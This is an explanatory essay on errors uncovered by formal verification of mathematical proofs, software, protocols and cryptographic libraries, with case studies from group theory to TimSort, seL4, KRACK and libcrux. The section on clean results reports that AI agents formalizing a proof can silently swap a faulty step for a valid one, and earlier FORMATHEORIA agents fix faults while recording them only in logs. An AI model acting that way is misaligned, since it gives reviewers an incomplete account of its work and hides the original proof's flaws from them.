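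That theorem is about unbalanced groups, which are defined using involutions. An involution is a symmetry that undoes itself when applied twice. Its centralizer consists of the symmetries that commute with it, meaning that the two can be applied in either order with the same result. Every finite group G also has a largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements, written O(G). (A subgroup is normal if relabelling by any symmetry in the group leaves it unchanged as a whole.) *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that G is unbalanced if it has an involution with centralizer C such that O(C) does not lie inside O(G).

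The even permutations of seven cards are an example. Swapping cards 1 and 2 and also cards 3 and 4 is an involution. The three rotations of cards 5, 6 and 7 commute with it and form a normal subgroup of its centralizer. But the whole group is simple, so its only normal subgroup of odd size is the trivial one, which cannot contain all three rotations. The Unbalanced Group Theorem classifies all the groups where this happens.

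The 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem relied on an assertion that turned out to have counterexamples. Group theorists had cited the proof for forty years without noticing the error. Because the assertion was false, Axiom had to find a different proof. The theorem is still true, and so is the classification, provided that Axiom's formal statement is faithful.

This is probably the most informative error found by formalizing pure mathematics so far. A group theorist might have been 99% sure the classification was true and still have thought it likely that some argument in its proof would need replacing. The formalization barely changed the first probability, but it identified the argument that needed replacing.

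### Errors that bring a theorem down

The clearest case of an error that invalidated a main theorem comes from physics. The standard theory of particle physics contains one Higgs field, and some physicists study a variant with two, the two-Higgs-doublet model. Such a model makes sense only if it is stable, meaning that its potential energy has a lowest value, since otherwise the fields could release energy forever. In 2006 Markos Maniatis and three colleagues published a widely cited paper with conditions for deciding which versions of the model are stable. When Joseph Tooby-Smith formalized the paper in Lean in 2026, he found an error in the argument that invalidates its main theorem. Anyone who used the theorem to accept or reject a particular model now has to check that conclusion again.

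This formalization changed more than the others, although the theorem is much less famous. Nobody had spent thirty years building on the theorem in ways that would have exposed a contradiction, so there was less reason to trust it beforehand. People were also using it to make decisions about models.

Nie and colleagues found a false theorem in a standard textbook, Bertram Huppert's *Endliche Gruppen I*. Their system, FORMATHEORIA, uses AI agents to formalize large parts of the classification from the original books and papers. It got stuck on Huppert's version of a theorem by Leonard Dickson, then produced counterexamples to it. The theorem lists the subgroups of certain groups built from a prime p and an exponent f. One type of subgroup on the list combines a group of pᵐ elements with a cyclic group of t elements. Huppert required t to divide (pᵐ − 1)/d and pᶠ − 1, but t must instead divide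 pᵐ − 1 and (pᶠ − 1)/d.

For odd p, d equals 2. With p = 3, f = 2 and m = 1, the correct conditions allow t to be 2, while Huppert's allow only 1. The group is then isomorphic to the group of even permutations of six objects, which has a six-element subgroup of the type that Huppert's conditions exclude. The theorem is therefore false as printed. Dickson's result holds once the d is moved, so this error is much less serious than the one in physics.

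Most of the errors found are milder still. In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a team of AI agents on two recent papers about problems posed by Paul Erdős. The work exposed a gap in a published proof concerning a question of Erdős and Ronald Graham, but the agents proved all seven target theorems in Lean, so the gap did not invalidate any of them. In a master's thesis on magmas (sets with a single operation and no required laws), Petracci used an infinite construction to show that one equation does not imply another. Formalizing the argument revealed errors in the informal version, but the conclusion held.

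Some reported errors may not be errors. The news story *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) concerns Robert Aumann's theorem that people who start from the same beliefs cannot knowingly agree to disagree. Axiom Math's system had flagged an assumption that Aumann stated but did not prove. When the economist Scott Kominers told his colleagues, they replied that this made sense and that Aumann knew it. The paper behind *Agree to Disagree*, Axiom's repository of the Lean files, has a more modest title that includes the phrase "assumption accounting". Making a hidden dependency explicit is useful, but calling the proof "broken" suggests that Aumann's reasoning failed.

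### How often does formalization find an error?

These cases don't show how often formalization finds mistakes, because most of them became known only after someone found one. Estimating that rate would require choosing a set of papers in advance, formalizing all of them, and reporting the results even for papers in which no mistakes were found.

FORMATHEORIA comes fairly close. People gave the system three books, and it followed their references to twelve more books and papers, for a total of 1,037 pages. It consulted those sources because the proof needed them, without regard to whether anyone suspected a mistake. Nie and colleagues describe four distinct faults, spread over four of the fifteen works, or about one for every 260 pages:

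- a wrong symbol in a definition, which appears in two of the books
- a lemma that omits a necessary condition
- Huppert's misplaced d
- an indexing error in a proof

Nie and colleagues present these four faults as representative examples, so the true count is probably higher. The agents repaired most of the problems automatically and recorded them only in their logs, and the researchers warn that their later search of the logs may have missed some. Only two of the four faults needed a person to look at them because the agents could not repair them. None of the four cast doubt on the major theorems at the end of the chain.

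Axiom's 34 deviations in 15,000 pages come to about one per 440 pages, but this count excludes minor problems, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. A rate per paper is even harder to determine. Axiom's announcement refers to more than 500 articles, while the project's website, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues' *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, lists 715 papers and books in one place and 139 source works in another. These figures give between 5 and 24 noteworthy deviations per hundred works. Several of the deviations may also come from the same paper.

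Zhang and colleagues checked two papers and found one gap, and the two-Higgs-doublet paper was among the first physics papers anyone had tried to formalize. Both results are a little alarming, but samples this small are compatible with almost any underlying error rate.

Published corrections provide another count, but they probably understate the number of errors because they include only mistakes that a reader noticed and an author or journal acknowledged. In *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues keep a running list of errors in a newer version of the classification proof, and they thank eighteen people by name for finding errors. Few papers have that many careful readers. The count can also rise quickly when many people are looking. Within weeks of OpenAI's mass release of papers, three had been retracted over a sign error, according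 to Xena.

### How selective reporting inflates the yield

Suppose 200 teams each formalize a different paper, and 20 of them find a serious error. Errors are more interesting to report, so 18 of those 20 teams write up their results, but only 36 of the other 180 do. Someone who reads all the reports will see 18 errors in 54 formalizations and conclude that a third of papers are seriously wrong, when the true figure is a tenth.

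The choice of targets can add to the distortion. Scholze picked a theorem because its proof worried him and others had avoided it. If the volunteers had found a fatal mistake, it would have been evidence about proofs that experts struggle to check, but not much evidence about ordinary papers. A list of errors could also count the same misprint twice if it included both FORMATHEORIA and an earlier Rocq formalization of the odd order theorem, one of the results in FORMATHEORIA. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier team may already have met two of the problems they describe.

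Small errors, by contrast, tend to go unreported, because a mathematician who notices a missing condition will often just add it and carry on. AI agents do the same thousands of times faster. Headlines therefore overstate how often formalization overturns a theorem, while the literature probably contains many more small mistakes than anyone has listed. Axiom has promised to publish its full list of errata, including the minor ones, and it would help if other projects did the same.

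Some apparent errors also come from the translation. One theorem in FORMATHEORIA's sources looked false because its first Lean version could not be proved. The agents had left out facts about a particular subgroup, which the book had introduced nine pages earlier. Reviewers sent back the first translation of eleven of the fourteen sections in that part of the book. A stalled proof is therefore not enough to show that the source is wrong. In LeanMarathon's tests, a commercial system working alone failed on both papers after tens of hours, though all seven target theorems turned out to be provable.

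### When nothing turns up

A clean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that the theorem is true, which we already knew, but not necessarily that the published proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, warn that a Lean proof can succeed even when the written one is wrong. An AI system told to translate a proof until Lean accepts it can replace a bad step with a good one without reporting the change, which gives the theorem a valid proof but leaves the original untested.

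So how much we learn about a paper from a clean result depends on how likely the team was to report a fault if there was one. Suppose a paper has a 20% chance of containing a false lemma. If a team follows the text line by line and would report nine in ten such lemmas, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2%. If a team of AI agents would report only two in ten, because it usually works around the fault silently, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 17%. The formal proof of the main theorem may be equally solid in both cases.

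Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is closer to the second kind. Anthropic's agents followed the broad strategy of Wiles and Taylor, but they proved the deepest supporting theorems only in the special cases they needed. They could easily have missed a mistake elsewhere in the general versions. Buzzard's team set out to build the theory properly, which is how Chambert-Loir found the faulty proof about divided powers.

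LeanMarathon's design should make silent departures from the source less common. It keeps the written proof of each lemma next to the Lean version, and an automatic check rejects any change that makes the two depend on different earlier results. The agent that drafts the initial plan may isolate doubtful parts of the source's mathematics but not repair them, so a gap is more likely to appear as a lemma that nobody can prove, where a person can see it. The check cannot guarantee that each written argument means the same as its Lean counterpart, but it makes a clean result somewhat more informative about the paper.

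### Simpler proofs and reusable libraries

Formalization has benefits besides finding mistakes. While working on Scholze's theorem, Johan Commelin found that a much more elementary construction could replace one of the heaviest ingredients in the proof, and Scholze better understood why the theorem is true. Hales's project produced a clearer proof of the Kepler conjecture. Axiom's work led to a new result in group theory as well as the new proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem.

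Human teams also produce libraries. The first formal proof of the odd order theorem took six years and about 150,000 lines, only about 40,000 of which were for the theorem itself. Most of the rest was general algebra that other people could use. When a project like this confirms a theorem that nobody doubted, the library may well be its most valuable result.

AI-written proofs have so far been less useful in this respect. Buzzard thinks Anthropic's code for Fermat's Last Theorem is robust enough to build on, but Anthropic says the code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. Someone who needs a supporting theorem in full generality will also find only a special case of it in the code. Nie and colleagues found that their agents worked faster than the human team on the odd order theorem but wrote substantially more code. They caution that speed alone does not produce a concise, reusable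 library.

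## Errors found by verifying programs, protocols and chips

Trying to verify a program is more likely to reveal a serious error than formalizing a famous theorem, because experts have usually been reading the theorem's proof for decades, while most programs have been checked only by their authors and by tests. The error may appear while someone is writing the specification, while a computer is searching a model of the design for counterexamples, or when someone can't finish the proof. Specifying usually takes much less work than proving, so if most errors appear during specification, a team could stop there and keep most of the benefit.

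### A sorting program with a broken invariant

TimSort is a sorting program that Tim Peters designed for Python in 2002. Java and Android later adopted it, and the computer scientists de Gouw and de Boer put the number of phones, computers and cloud services that use it well into the billions. In 2015 their team tried to prove it correct and found that it could crash. *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* (de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) gives the full account.

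TimSort works through a list from left to right and divides it into runs, which are stretches already in order. It keeps a stack of the lengths of runs still to be merged, and merges neighbouring runs as it goes. After each round of merging, every run on the stack is supposed to be longer than the next one, and longer than the next two combined. A condition like this, which a program must keep restoring, is called an invariant.

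The invariant limits how many runs can be waiting at once. Every run except the last in the list has at least 16 items, so the shortest four that satisfy the invariant have 52, 34, 17 and 16 items. A fifth run would bring the total to at least 120, so a list with fewer than 120 items never needs room for five runs. By the same reasoning, 39 places are enough for the longest list Java allows, and the programmers set aside 40.

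However, the part of the program that restores the invariant looked only at the last three runs. Suppose the stack holds 120, 80, 25 and 20, which satisfies the invariant, and a run of 30 arrives:

120, 80, 25, 20, 30

Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, and also less than 30, the program merges the 25 with the 20:

120, 80, 45, 30

The program checks the last three runs again and stops, because 80 is more than 45 + 30 and 45 is more than 30. But 120 is less than 80 + 45, so the invariant no longer holds for the first run, which the program did not check.

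De Gouw and colleagues arranged a list so that this happened repeatedly, which made more runs pile up than the programmers had allowed for. A list of 67,108,864 items needed 41 places, and Java crashed. Android had set aside less room for medium-sized lists, so 65,536 items were enough to crash it.

The team found the bug while looking for a harder challenge for KeY, a proof tool for Java, after using it to verify two simpler sorting programs. They took the invariant from comments in TimSort's source code and tried to prove that the program maintained it. They couldn't prove one goal. They could assume the invariant for the last three runs and for all the runs before the fourth from the end, but couldn't derive it for the fourth from the end itself. The failed goal showed where the invariant broke and what check to add. They then proved that the corrected program always finishes and never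 crashes, but gave up on proving that its output is sorted. The Dutch research institute CWI reports that the proof took more than two million inference steps.

Writing the specification had not exposed the error in TimSort. The comments already stated the invariant precisely, and its maintainers believed that the program restored it. Java's developers had dealt with an earlier crash by raising one of the stack sizes from 19 to 24, without noticing why the old size was too small. After the error was discovered in 2015, the Python and Android developers corrected the merging step. Java's developers enlarged the stack again, relying on a pen-and-paper analysis of the worst case that nobody has checked by machine.

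### A protocol trusted for 17 years

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two computers on a network confirm each other's identity. It uses public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message for Bob but only Bob can read it. If Alice and Bob already have each other's public keys, three messages are enough. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted for Bob. Bob returns her number along with one of his own, encrypted for Alice. Alice then sends Bob's number back, encrypted for him. Each concludes that only the other could have read and returned the number.

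Lowe (1995) showed in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* that Bob's conclusion can be wrong. Suppose Mallory is a dishonest but legitimate user of the network, and Alice starts an ordinary session with him.

1. Alice sends Mallory her name and her number, encrypted for Mallory.
2. Mallory decrypts them, encrypts them again for Bob, and sends them to Bob under Alice's name.
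3. Bob replies with both numbers, encrypted for Alice. Mallory can't read this message, but he forwards it to her.
4. Alice takes it for Mallory's own reply. She decrypts it and sends Bob's number to Mallory, encrypted for Mallory.
5. Mallory decrypts Bob's number and returns it to Bob.

Bob now believes he is talking to Alice. If Bob is a bank, Mallory can tell it to move £1,000 from Alice's account to Mallory's. Bob can prevent the attack just by including his name in his reply. Alice is expecting a message with Mallory's name in it, so she will reject one that names Bob.

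Lowe's second paper, *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, explains how a computer can find the attack. FDR is a model checker, a program that explores every sequence of events a model allows and reports any that violate a specification. Lowe modelled Alice, Bob and an intruder who can intercept, replay and forge messages. He required that Alice complete a session with Bob only if Bob took part, and that Bob complete a session with Alice only if Alice took part. The model met the first requirement but violated the second, and FDR produced the sequence of messages that Mallory uses.

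An earlier published proof that the protocol was secure was wrong. Lowe's success probably owed a lot to two decisions he made before running FDR. He stated the two directions of authentication separately, and he let the intruder be an ordinary user whom Alice might choose to talk to. A model in which all legitimate users are honest would not contain the attack, so no search of it would find one.

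Lowe needed a proof to show that the corrected protocol was safe, although a search had been enough to find the attack. In 1995 he could only conjecture that the corrected version was safe. FDR later found no attack on a system with one Alice and one Bob who each take part in a single run, but this did not rule out an attack in which an intruder combines information from several runs. Lowe ruled that out by proving by hand that an attack on a system of any size would imply an attack on the small one.

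### Counting the faults in seL4

Unusually, the team that verified seL4, a small operating-system kernel (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant), counted its faults at several stages. The developers wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do, then a detailed design that could be run and tested, and finally the C code. They proved first that the design meets the abstract specification, then that the C code meets the design. The table gives the figures from Klein (2009).

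| Stage | Faults found | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Using the kernel before the C proof began in earnest | 16 | not given |
| Proving that the design meets the specification | about 250 | 8 person-years |
| Proving that the C code meets the design | 144 | under 3 person-years |

The middle figure is approximate. This stage led to about 500 changes to the specification and design, of which about half related to bugs and the rest made the proof easier. Heiser's slides (2009) give a somewhat higher count of about 150 bugs in the design and 150 in the specification. For the C code, Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the team's own tally, gives the same split of 16 and 144.

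The 16 faults found before the proof turned up when students used the kernel in their projects and when developers moved it to another kind of processor. Neither group was running a campaign to find bugs, while the proof took years of work. A thorough fuzzing campaign would probably have found many of the 144 faults that the proof found, so these counts don't show that proof finds nine times as many faults as testing.

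The figures are better evidence of how doubtful the code was. The team verified about 7,500 lines of C that people had already been running, and found roughly one fault for every 52 lines. Even a 1% estimate of the chance that this code had no faults would have been far too high. As with the 15,000-page classification proof, the useful information was in the details of each fault.

The two proofs also found different kinds of fault. Problems in the design included missing checks on user input and operations that broke an invariant halfway through. None of the faults in the C code were errors in an algorithm, because the first proof had already dealt with those. They were mostly typing errors, misreadings of the design, and places the programmers had forgotten to update. For example, one check for active interrupts tested for the wrong value. Many of these small mistakes could still have crashed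 the kernel or opened a security hole. Klein was surprised by how many simple typing errors the first proof found in the design, since the team had tested it fairly well.

The work on the C code also improved the specifications. The team changed them in 34 places to show implementation limits that users should know about, such as the maximum size of certain identifiers.

### Amazon's models and Amazon's proofs

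Amazon's engineers have found serious faults without writing proofs. They describe a design in TLA+, Leslie Lamport's language for systems in which many things happen at once, and search the description with a model checker. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) lists six designs checked this way, each described in under a thousand lines. The model checker found ten faults in five of them, and others in proposed fixes and optimizations. One fault in DynamoDB, a database service, appeared only after a sequence of 35 steps and had survived design reviews, code reviews and testing. In the sixth design, the engineers missed a fault that could have stopped the system from making progress, because they had not set the model checker to look for that kind of failure. Newcombe and colleagues chose these six designs as examples, so the results don't show how often TLA+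 finds a fault.

Amazon's work on Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in an application, allows a more direct comparison. The developers wrote a simple model of Cedar in Lean and a much longer production version in Rust (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024, *How We Built Cedar*). They proved properties of the model, then compared its results with those of the Rust code on millions of generated inputs. They also tested the Rust code directly against stated properties, such as that printing a rule as text and reading it back gives the same rule.

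| Method | Faults found |
|---|---|
| Proving properties of the Lean model | 4 |
| Comparing the model with the Rust code | 10 |
| Testing the Rust code against stated properties | 11 |

All four faults found by proof were in the validator, which checks rules in advance to prevent type errors, such as checking whether one user is less than another. Lean accepts a recursive function only if it can be shown to finish, and working out that proof for the validator exposed a case in which it would run forever. Disselkoen and colleagues think this fault would have been hard to find by testing. They found the other three while trying to prove that rules the validator accepts can't cause type errors.

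Testing found 21 of the 25 faults, but the methods examined different things. The tests covered nearly 16,000 lines of Rust, while the validator's model has only 532 lines. Comparing the model with the code also can't reveal a mistake that both contain, because both will give the same wrong answer. Still, ten of the faults were found because the developers had written a precise model, and finding them did not require proving a theorem about it.

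### When the specification is at fault

Some faults in a specification make verification succeed. Suppose a chip must acknowledge every request. If an error in the model means that no request ever arrives, the requirement holds vacuously and the model checker reports a pass. In *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking*, Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David and colleagues (2001) reported from their experience of verifying hardware at IBM that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design. They found that each vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the chip's surroundings.

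This summarizes one group's experience rather than a count from a defined set of projects, and it applies only to first runs. It still suggests that a pass on a first run deserves much less trust than people would naturally give it. The tool can easily detect empty passes. For each requirement that passes, it can look for an example in which a request arrives and is acknowledged. If it can't find one, the pass was empty.

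In the 1990s many people wrote specifications in Z, a notation based on set theory, without running any proof tool on them. Martin (1997) reported that they usually justified this by arguing that writing a specification improved a system at little extra cost, whereas reasoning formally about the specification was expensive and brought few further benefits.

In the same year, Mark Saaltink published the results of mechanically checking a number of Z specifications, including some of industrial significance. Rushby reports that most of them contained flaws. The technique, called domain checking, checks whether a specification ever applies a function where it has no meaning, for example by referring to the longest job in a queue that might be empty. Rushby gives no exact figures and doesn't say how serious the flaws were. Other researchers have found flaws in his own specifications, though none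 of these flaws invalidated the theorems he had proved. But he thinks a specification never analysed by machine is even less likely to be correct than a program never run, because most people have better intuitions about programs.

In *Run Your Research* (2012), Casey Klein and colleagues turned the definitions in nine papers from a 2009 functional programming conference into models that a computer could run, and found mistakes in all nine. If 70% of such papers contained mistakes, all nine papers in a random sample would contain one only about 4% of the time, so the true rate is probably higher than 70%. This count includes mistakes that are easy to correct, and it comes from a single conference. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that an AI agent found a small, fixable error in a 45-page handwritten proof that it formalized over a weekend.

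Klein's team found these mistakes by making the definitions precise enough to run, then testing them on examples and randomly generated inputs. They wrote no machine-checked proofs. The authors and referees had presumably read the same definitions carefully, but readers easily fill in what a definition must have meant and can miss errors that appear when a computer runs it as written.

### How much comes from specifying, and how much from proving?

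The main argument for stopping at the specification is that it saves effort. The abstract specification of seL4 took about four person-months, while the proofs specific to the kernel took 11 person-years. Amazon's TLA+ models, Lowe's search and the nine-paper study all found faults without a machine-checked proof, and so did most of the work on Cedar. Even when people write a proof, much of the effort goes into working out what to prove. De Gouw and colleagues spent about three person-months on their first verification of TimSort, much of it on revising specifications that turned out to be wrong or too weak. Redoing those proofs later, with the finished specifications and an improved version of KeY, took them about a week.

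Some faults appear only when someone attempts a proof. TimSort's invariant had been written down for years before a failed proof showed that the program didn't maintain it. The proof about seL4's design exposed about 250 faults, and 80% of the work went into establishing invariants. Many of those invariants were not in the original specification, so the team had to discover what was always true of the kernel, and each failed attempt showed that they had misunderstood something. Because proving was partly a way of specifying, it is hard to separate the credit due to each.

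Nearly all the faults were found before a proof was finished, through specifying, searching, testing or getting stuck. Completing a proof doesn't reveal more faults, but it establishes that none remain, as far as the specification and its assumptions go. After correcting 144 faults in the C code, the seL4 team could not tell from the count alone whether any remained, and finding so many was, if anything, a reason to expect more.

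Whether that assurance is worth years of work depends on how much harm a single remaining fault could do. Suppose testing leaves an average of three faults in a program, scattered at random. The chance that none remain is then about 5%. If further testing halves the average, ordinary users will run into about half as much trouble, which may be all they need. But the chance that none remain rises only to about 22%, and an attacker with unlimited time to search may need only one fault. A completed proof is therefore worth much more for a kernel that has to confine hostile programs than for a tool whose users can report a crash and wait for a fix.

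For most other software, the evidence favours writing a precise specification, checking that it isn't vacuous, and testing the code against it before deciding whether to attempt a proof. As AI agents make proofs easier, there is less reason to stop before attempting one, and Tolmach and Klaus argue that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck. Someone still has to decide what the program should do, and in most of these projects much of the learning came from making that decision.

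## Faults found in systems that had been verified

A proof covers only part of any real system, and engineers call the edge of that part the verification boundary. Code outside the boundary, such as a wrapper that passes data to a verified routine, depends on ordinary methods such as testing and review to be correct. Several researchers have searched finished systems for faults on both sides of the boundary.

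### Random tests of a verified compiler

A compiler can silently turn a correct program into machine code that gives the wrong answer. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that looks for such failures by generating random C programs. Each program has only one correct result on a given type of machine. The team compiled each one with several compilers and compared what the compiled versions printed. A compiler that disagreed with the others was probably at fault. Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs in eleven compilers, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two widely used open-source compilers.

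One of the eleven was CompCert, the verified C compiler. Csmith found six faults that made CompCert produce wrong code without warning. In one, CompCert treated −1 as greater than 1 because it compared the numbers as if neither could be negative. All six were in the unverified front end, which prepares a C program for the verified stages. Two more faults came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the rule that a certain number must fit in 16 bits. The developers had assumed, correctly, that the next program in the chain would reject larger numbers.

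Csmith found no faults in the verified middle part of CompCert, which rearranges a program to make it faster. Csmith had been tuned to test this part, and it found faults there in all the other compilers it tested. By early 2011, it had been used on CompCert for about six CPU-years, and the version of CompCert then in development was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find errors that produced wrong code.

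In another experiment, the team ran a million programs through 21 versions of GCC and LLVM, using a little over two CPU-years. The newest GCC miscompiled about 54 of the million. The six CPU-years of testing on CompCert would probably have detected errors even if they were much rarer than in GCC. CompCert attempts fewer optimizations than GCC, so some of the difference may come from its simpler design. Its main developer responded to the front-end faults by extending the proof to cover the kind of code where they occurred.

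### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that have to agree even when messages go missing or a machine crashes. Programmers often make mistakes in the protocols that achieve this. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 faults found during more than eight months of reading and testing three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar.

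| Location | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code linking the system to the network and disk, or its runtime | 11 | A server crashes when a request arrives in two pieces |
| Specification | 2 | A program that carries out a request twice still passes |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool reports success after the prover crashes |
| Protocols | 0 | |

Most of the eleven faults in the first row came from wrong assumptions about the network or disk. Chapar's algorithms, for instance, assume a network that never loses or duplicates a message, but its servers used a type of connection that can do both. A duplicated message could bring back an old value, so a user could see a reply without the request that prompted it. Chapar's developers answered, correctly, that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as their model says, but the network Chapar ran on did not.

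IronFleet's specification had a less obvious gap. It did not require the system to ignore duplicate requests, although the code did so. This matters because a customer expects to pay once even if the network delivers a payment request twice. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the duplicate check, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, but they added a comment to the code to make it clear. Breaking a program on purpose and rerunning the proof is a good way to find out what its specification doesn't require.

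The worst fault in the tools was in the program that ran IronFleet's proofs. If the prover crashed, the program reported that verification had succeeded, even for code that asserted something false. The downloadable copy of IronFleet included incompatible files that made the prover crash. None of the tool faults were in the core that does the reasoning, which fits Rushby's view that the core is the smallest hazard.

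Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for faults in the verified systems' protocols and found none. They also sampled 555 reported bugs from four unverified production systems, and 12 were in protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, because the production systems are far larger, have many more users and were searched for bugs in a different way.

We can still roughly compare the verified prototypes with the production systems by leaving out features that the prototypes lacked. The production systems had 58 bugs in communication, recovery, logging and protocols, of which 12 were in protocols. None of the 11 faults in the verified systems' running code were in protocols. If protocol faults were the same share of faults in both groups, that would happen only about 8% of the time. This suggests that the proofs helped, though the numbers are small.

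Verified code caused one of the eleven faults in running code. When one of Verdi's servers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function generated from verified code ran out of memory while listing what the server had missed. The proof showed that the function returns the right list but did not cover how much memory the function needs.

The sample also shows that verifying a production system's protocol would prevent few of its bugs. Of the 555 bugs, 2% were in protocols and 70% were in storage and management tools.

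### A secure handshake on an insecure network

In 2017 nearly all protected Wi-Fi networks used a standard called WPA2. When a phone joins such a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new encryption key. Researchers had proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and, separately, that the encryption is secure. That year Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack called KRACK. According to *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, a post by the formal methods company Galois, the attack can completely remove the privacy that WPA2 is meant to provide.

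The phone installs the key when it receives the third message, then sends the fourth. If the fourth message doesn't arrive, the access point resends the third, and the phone installs the same key again. This resets a counter that is supposed to make the encryption of every packet different. An attacker can cause the reset by blocking the fourth message.

WPA2 encrypts a packet by combining it with a stream of secret digits that depends on the key and the counter. After the counter resets, the phone reuses the same digits for new packets. An attacker who can guess what one packet contained can work out the digits, then use them to read another packet encrypted with them. The attacker never learns the key, so the theorem about the handshake remains true.

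The encryption proof assumed that the counter never repeats under the same key, and nobody had proved that the handshake guarantees this. The handshake proof would have succeeded whether or not a phone could reinstall a key, so it provided no evidence about such attacks.

The omission was easy to miss because the standard has no formal description of which messages a device should accept at each stage, as the cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017). Programmers had to work from scraps of pseudocode that lead to the vulnerable behaviour. The result was even worse on Android 6, where replaying the third message made the phone install an all-zero key.

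In 2020 Cas Cremers and colleagues published *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, which presents the first model detailed enough to detect KRACK. The model covers the handshake together with the encryption and features such as sleep mode. It took about 12 person-months, much of it spent understanding a standard of more than 3,000 pages. Cremers and colleagues proved that the patched protocol keeps the keys between a phone and an access point secure. The same model reproduces the attack on the original version, which is good reason to think that it includes the details the earlier proofs left out.

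### The dispute over libcrux

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) contains the largest recent collection of faults in verified software. Kobeissi, who runs the cryptographic code auditing company Symbolic Software, reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries from Cryspen, which the paper calls CE Labs. The messaging service Signal uses some of this code. Nine of the vulnerabilities were in code that nobody had verified, and four were in specifications or proofs.

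Some of the nine faults are serious. One, involving the order of bytes in memory, caused decryption failures in Signal's software. Another made libcrux generate different keys and signatures from the same starting data on different computers. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) traces this difference to a substitute routine for processors that lack a particular instruction. It also describes a message counter in hpke-rs that returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, which would make the library reuse the same secret digits, as in the KRACK attack.

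Two more of the nine were in the code that checks ML-DSA signatures, a new kind of digital signature designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) explains that the checker must reject a signature containing numbers that are too large. For the smallest version of ML-DSA, the limit should have been 130,994, but the code used 262,066. The format cannot represent a number above 131,072, so the check could never reject a signature.

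The other four faults were in the formal material. Three involved ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key, designed to withstand attacks even by quantum computers.

| Subject | What the developers wrote | What they should have written |
|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM rounding | Add 1,664 before dividing by 2ᵈ | Add half of 2ᵈ |
| ML-KEM encryption | Add polynomials in two different representations | Convert them to the same representation first |
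| ML-KEM data format | Each number fits in 1 bit | Each number fits in 12 bits |
| ML-DSA multiplication | x times x | x times y |

The rounding fault shows how wrong a specification can be without affecting users. Decompressing zero should give zero, but with d = 1 the specification gives (0 + 1,664)/2, or 832. The program used the right formula. None of the four faults made the running program compute anything incorrectly.

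#### The developers' account

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied to the first findings before Kobeissi published these four. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) says that Cryspen has verified many of libcrux's core modules but not all its code, and that the library is young and still in pre-release. He admits that he introduced the fault in the substitute routine. In his experience, bugs repeatedly turn up in wrappers and platform-specific code, but not in large verified components. He writes that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" and invites people to look for some.

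Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, answered the same day in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), citing the three ML-KEM faults. Whether this refutes Bhargavan depends on what he meant by code. If he meant the program that people run, none of the four faults contradicts his statement. Independent tests also support him. In *cross checking post quantum kem part 2*, bshastry reports about 10 million test runs comparing libcrux's ML-KEM with other libraries, with no disagreements. But *cross checking post quantum kem part 3*, which describes a later campaign of about 181 million comparisons, warns that such a total does not show how much of the underlying code the tests reached.

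But the faults do show that some of the code had not been verified. A correct program cannot be proved to match a wrong specification, so nobody can have completed such a proof. Symbolic Software found that the build accepted the relevant encryption module without checking its proof, although the project's status file listed the module's correctness as verified. The build also skipped the proofs of slow modules unless someone changed a setting, and the firm found no automatic run that changed it. The false claim about 1-bit numbers was in one of these modules. These findings are hard to reconcile with Bhargavan's earlier statement that every change to the code must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it.

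In the multiplication fault, Cryspen's developers defined a function that ignores its second input, so 3 times 0 is 9. They then assumed, without proof, several facts about it that are true of ordinary multiplication, such as that multiplying by zero gives zero. Symbolic Software concludes that every proof built on these assumptions is unsound. The assumptions do contradict the definition, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. However, the developers had hidden the definition from the automatic prover, and real processors multiply correctly. A proof that used only the assumed facts may therefore still be right about the processor, although readers have much less reason to trust it.

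#### How far to trust the critic

Kobeissi has a stake in this dispute. His firm, Symbolic Software, says in *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) that Cryspen closed the firm's proposed fixes, accused it of irresponsible disclosure and blocked it from Cryspen's code repositories. Symbolic Software has since released hpke-ng, which competes directly with hpke-rs. The firm's posts make sweeping statements about Cryspen's motives, which deserve more caution than the technical findings.

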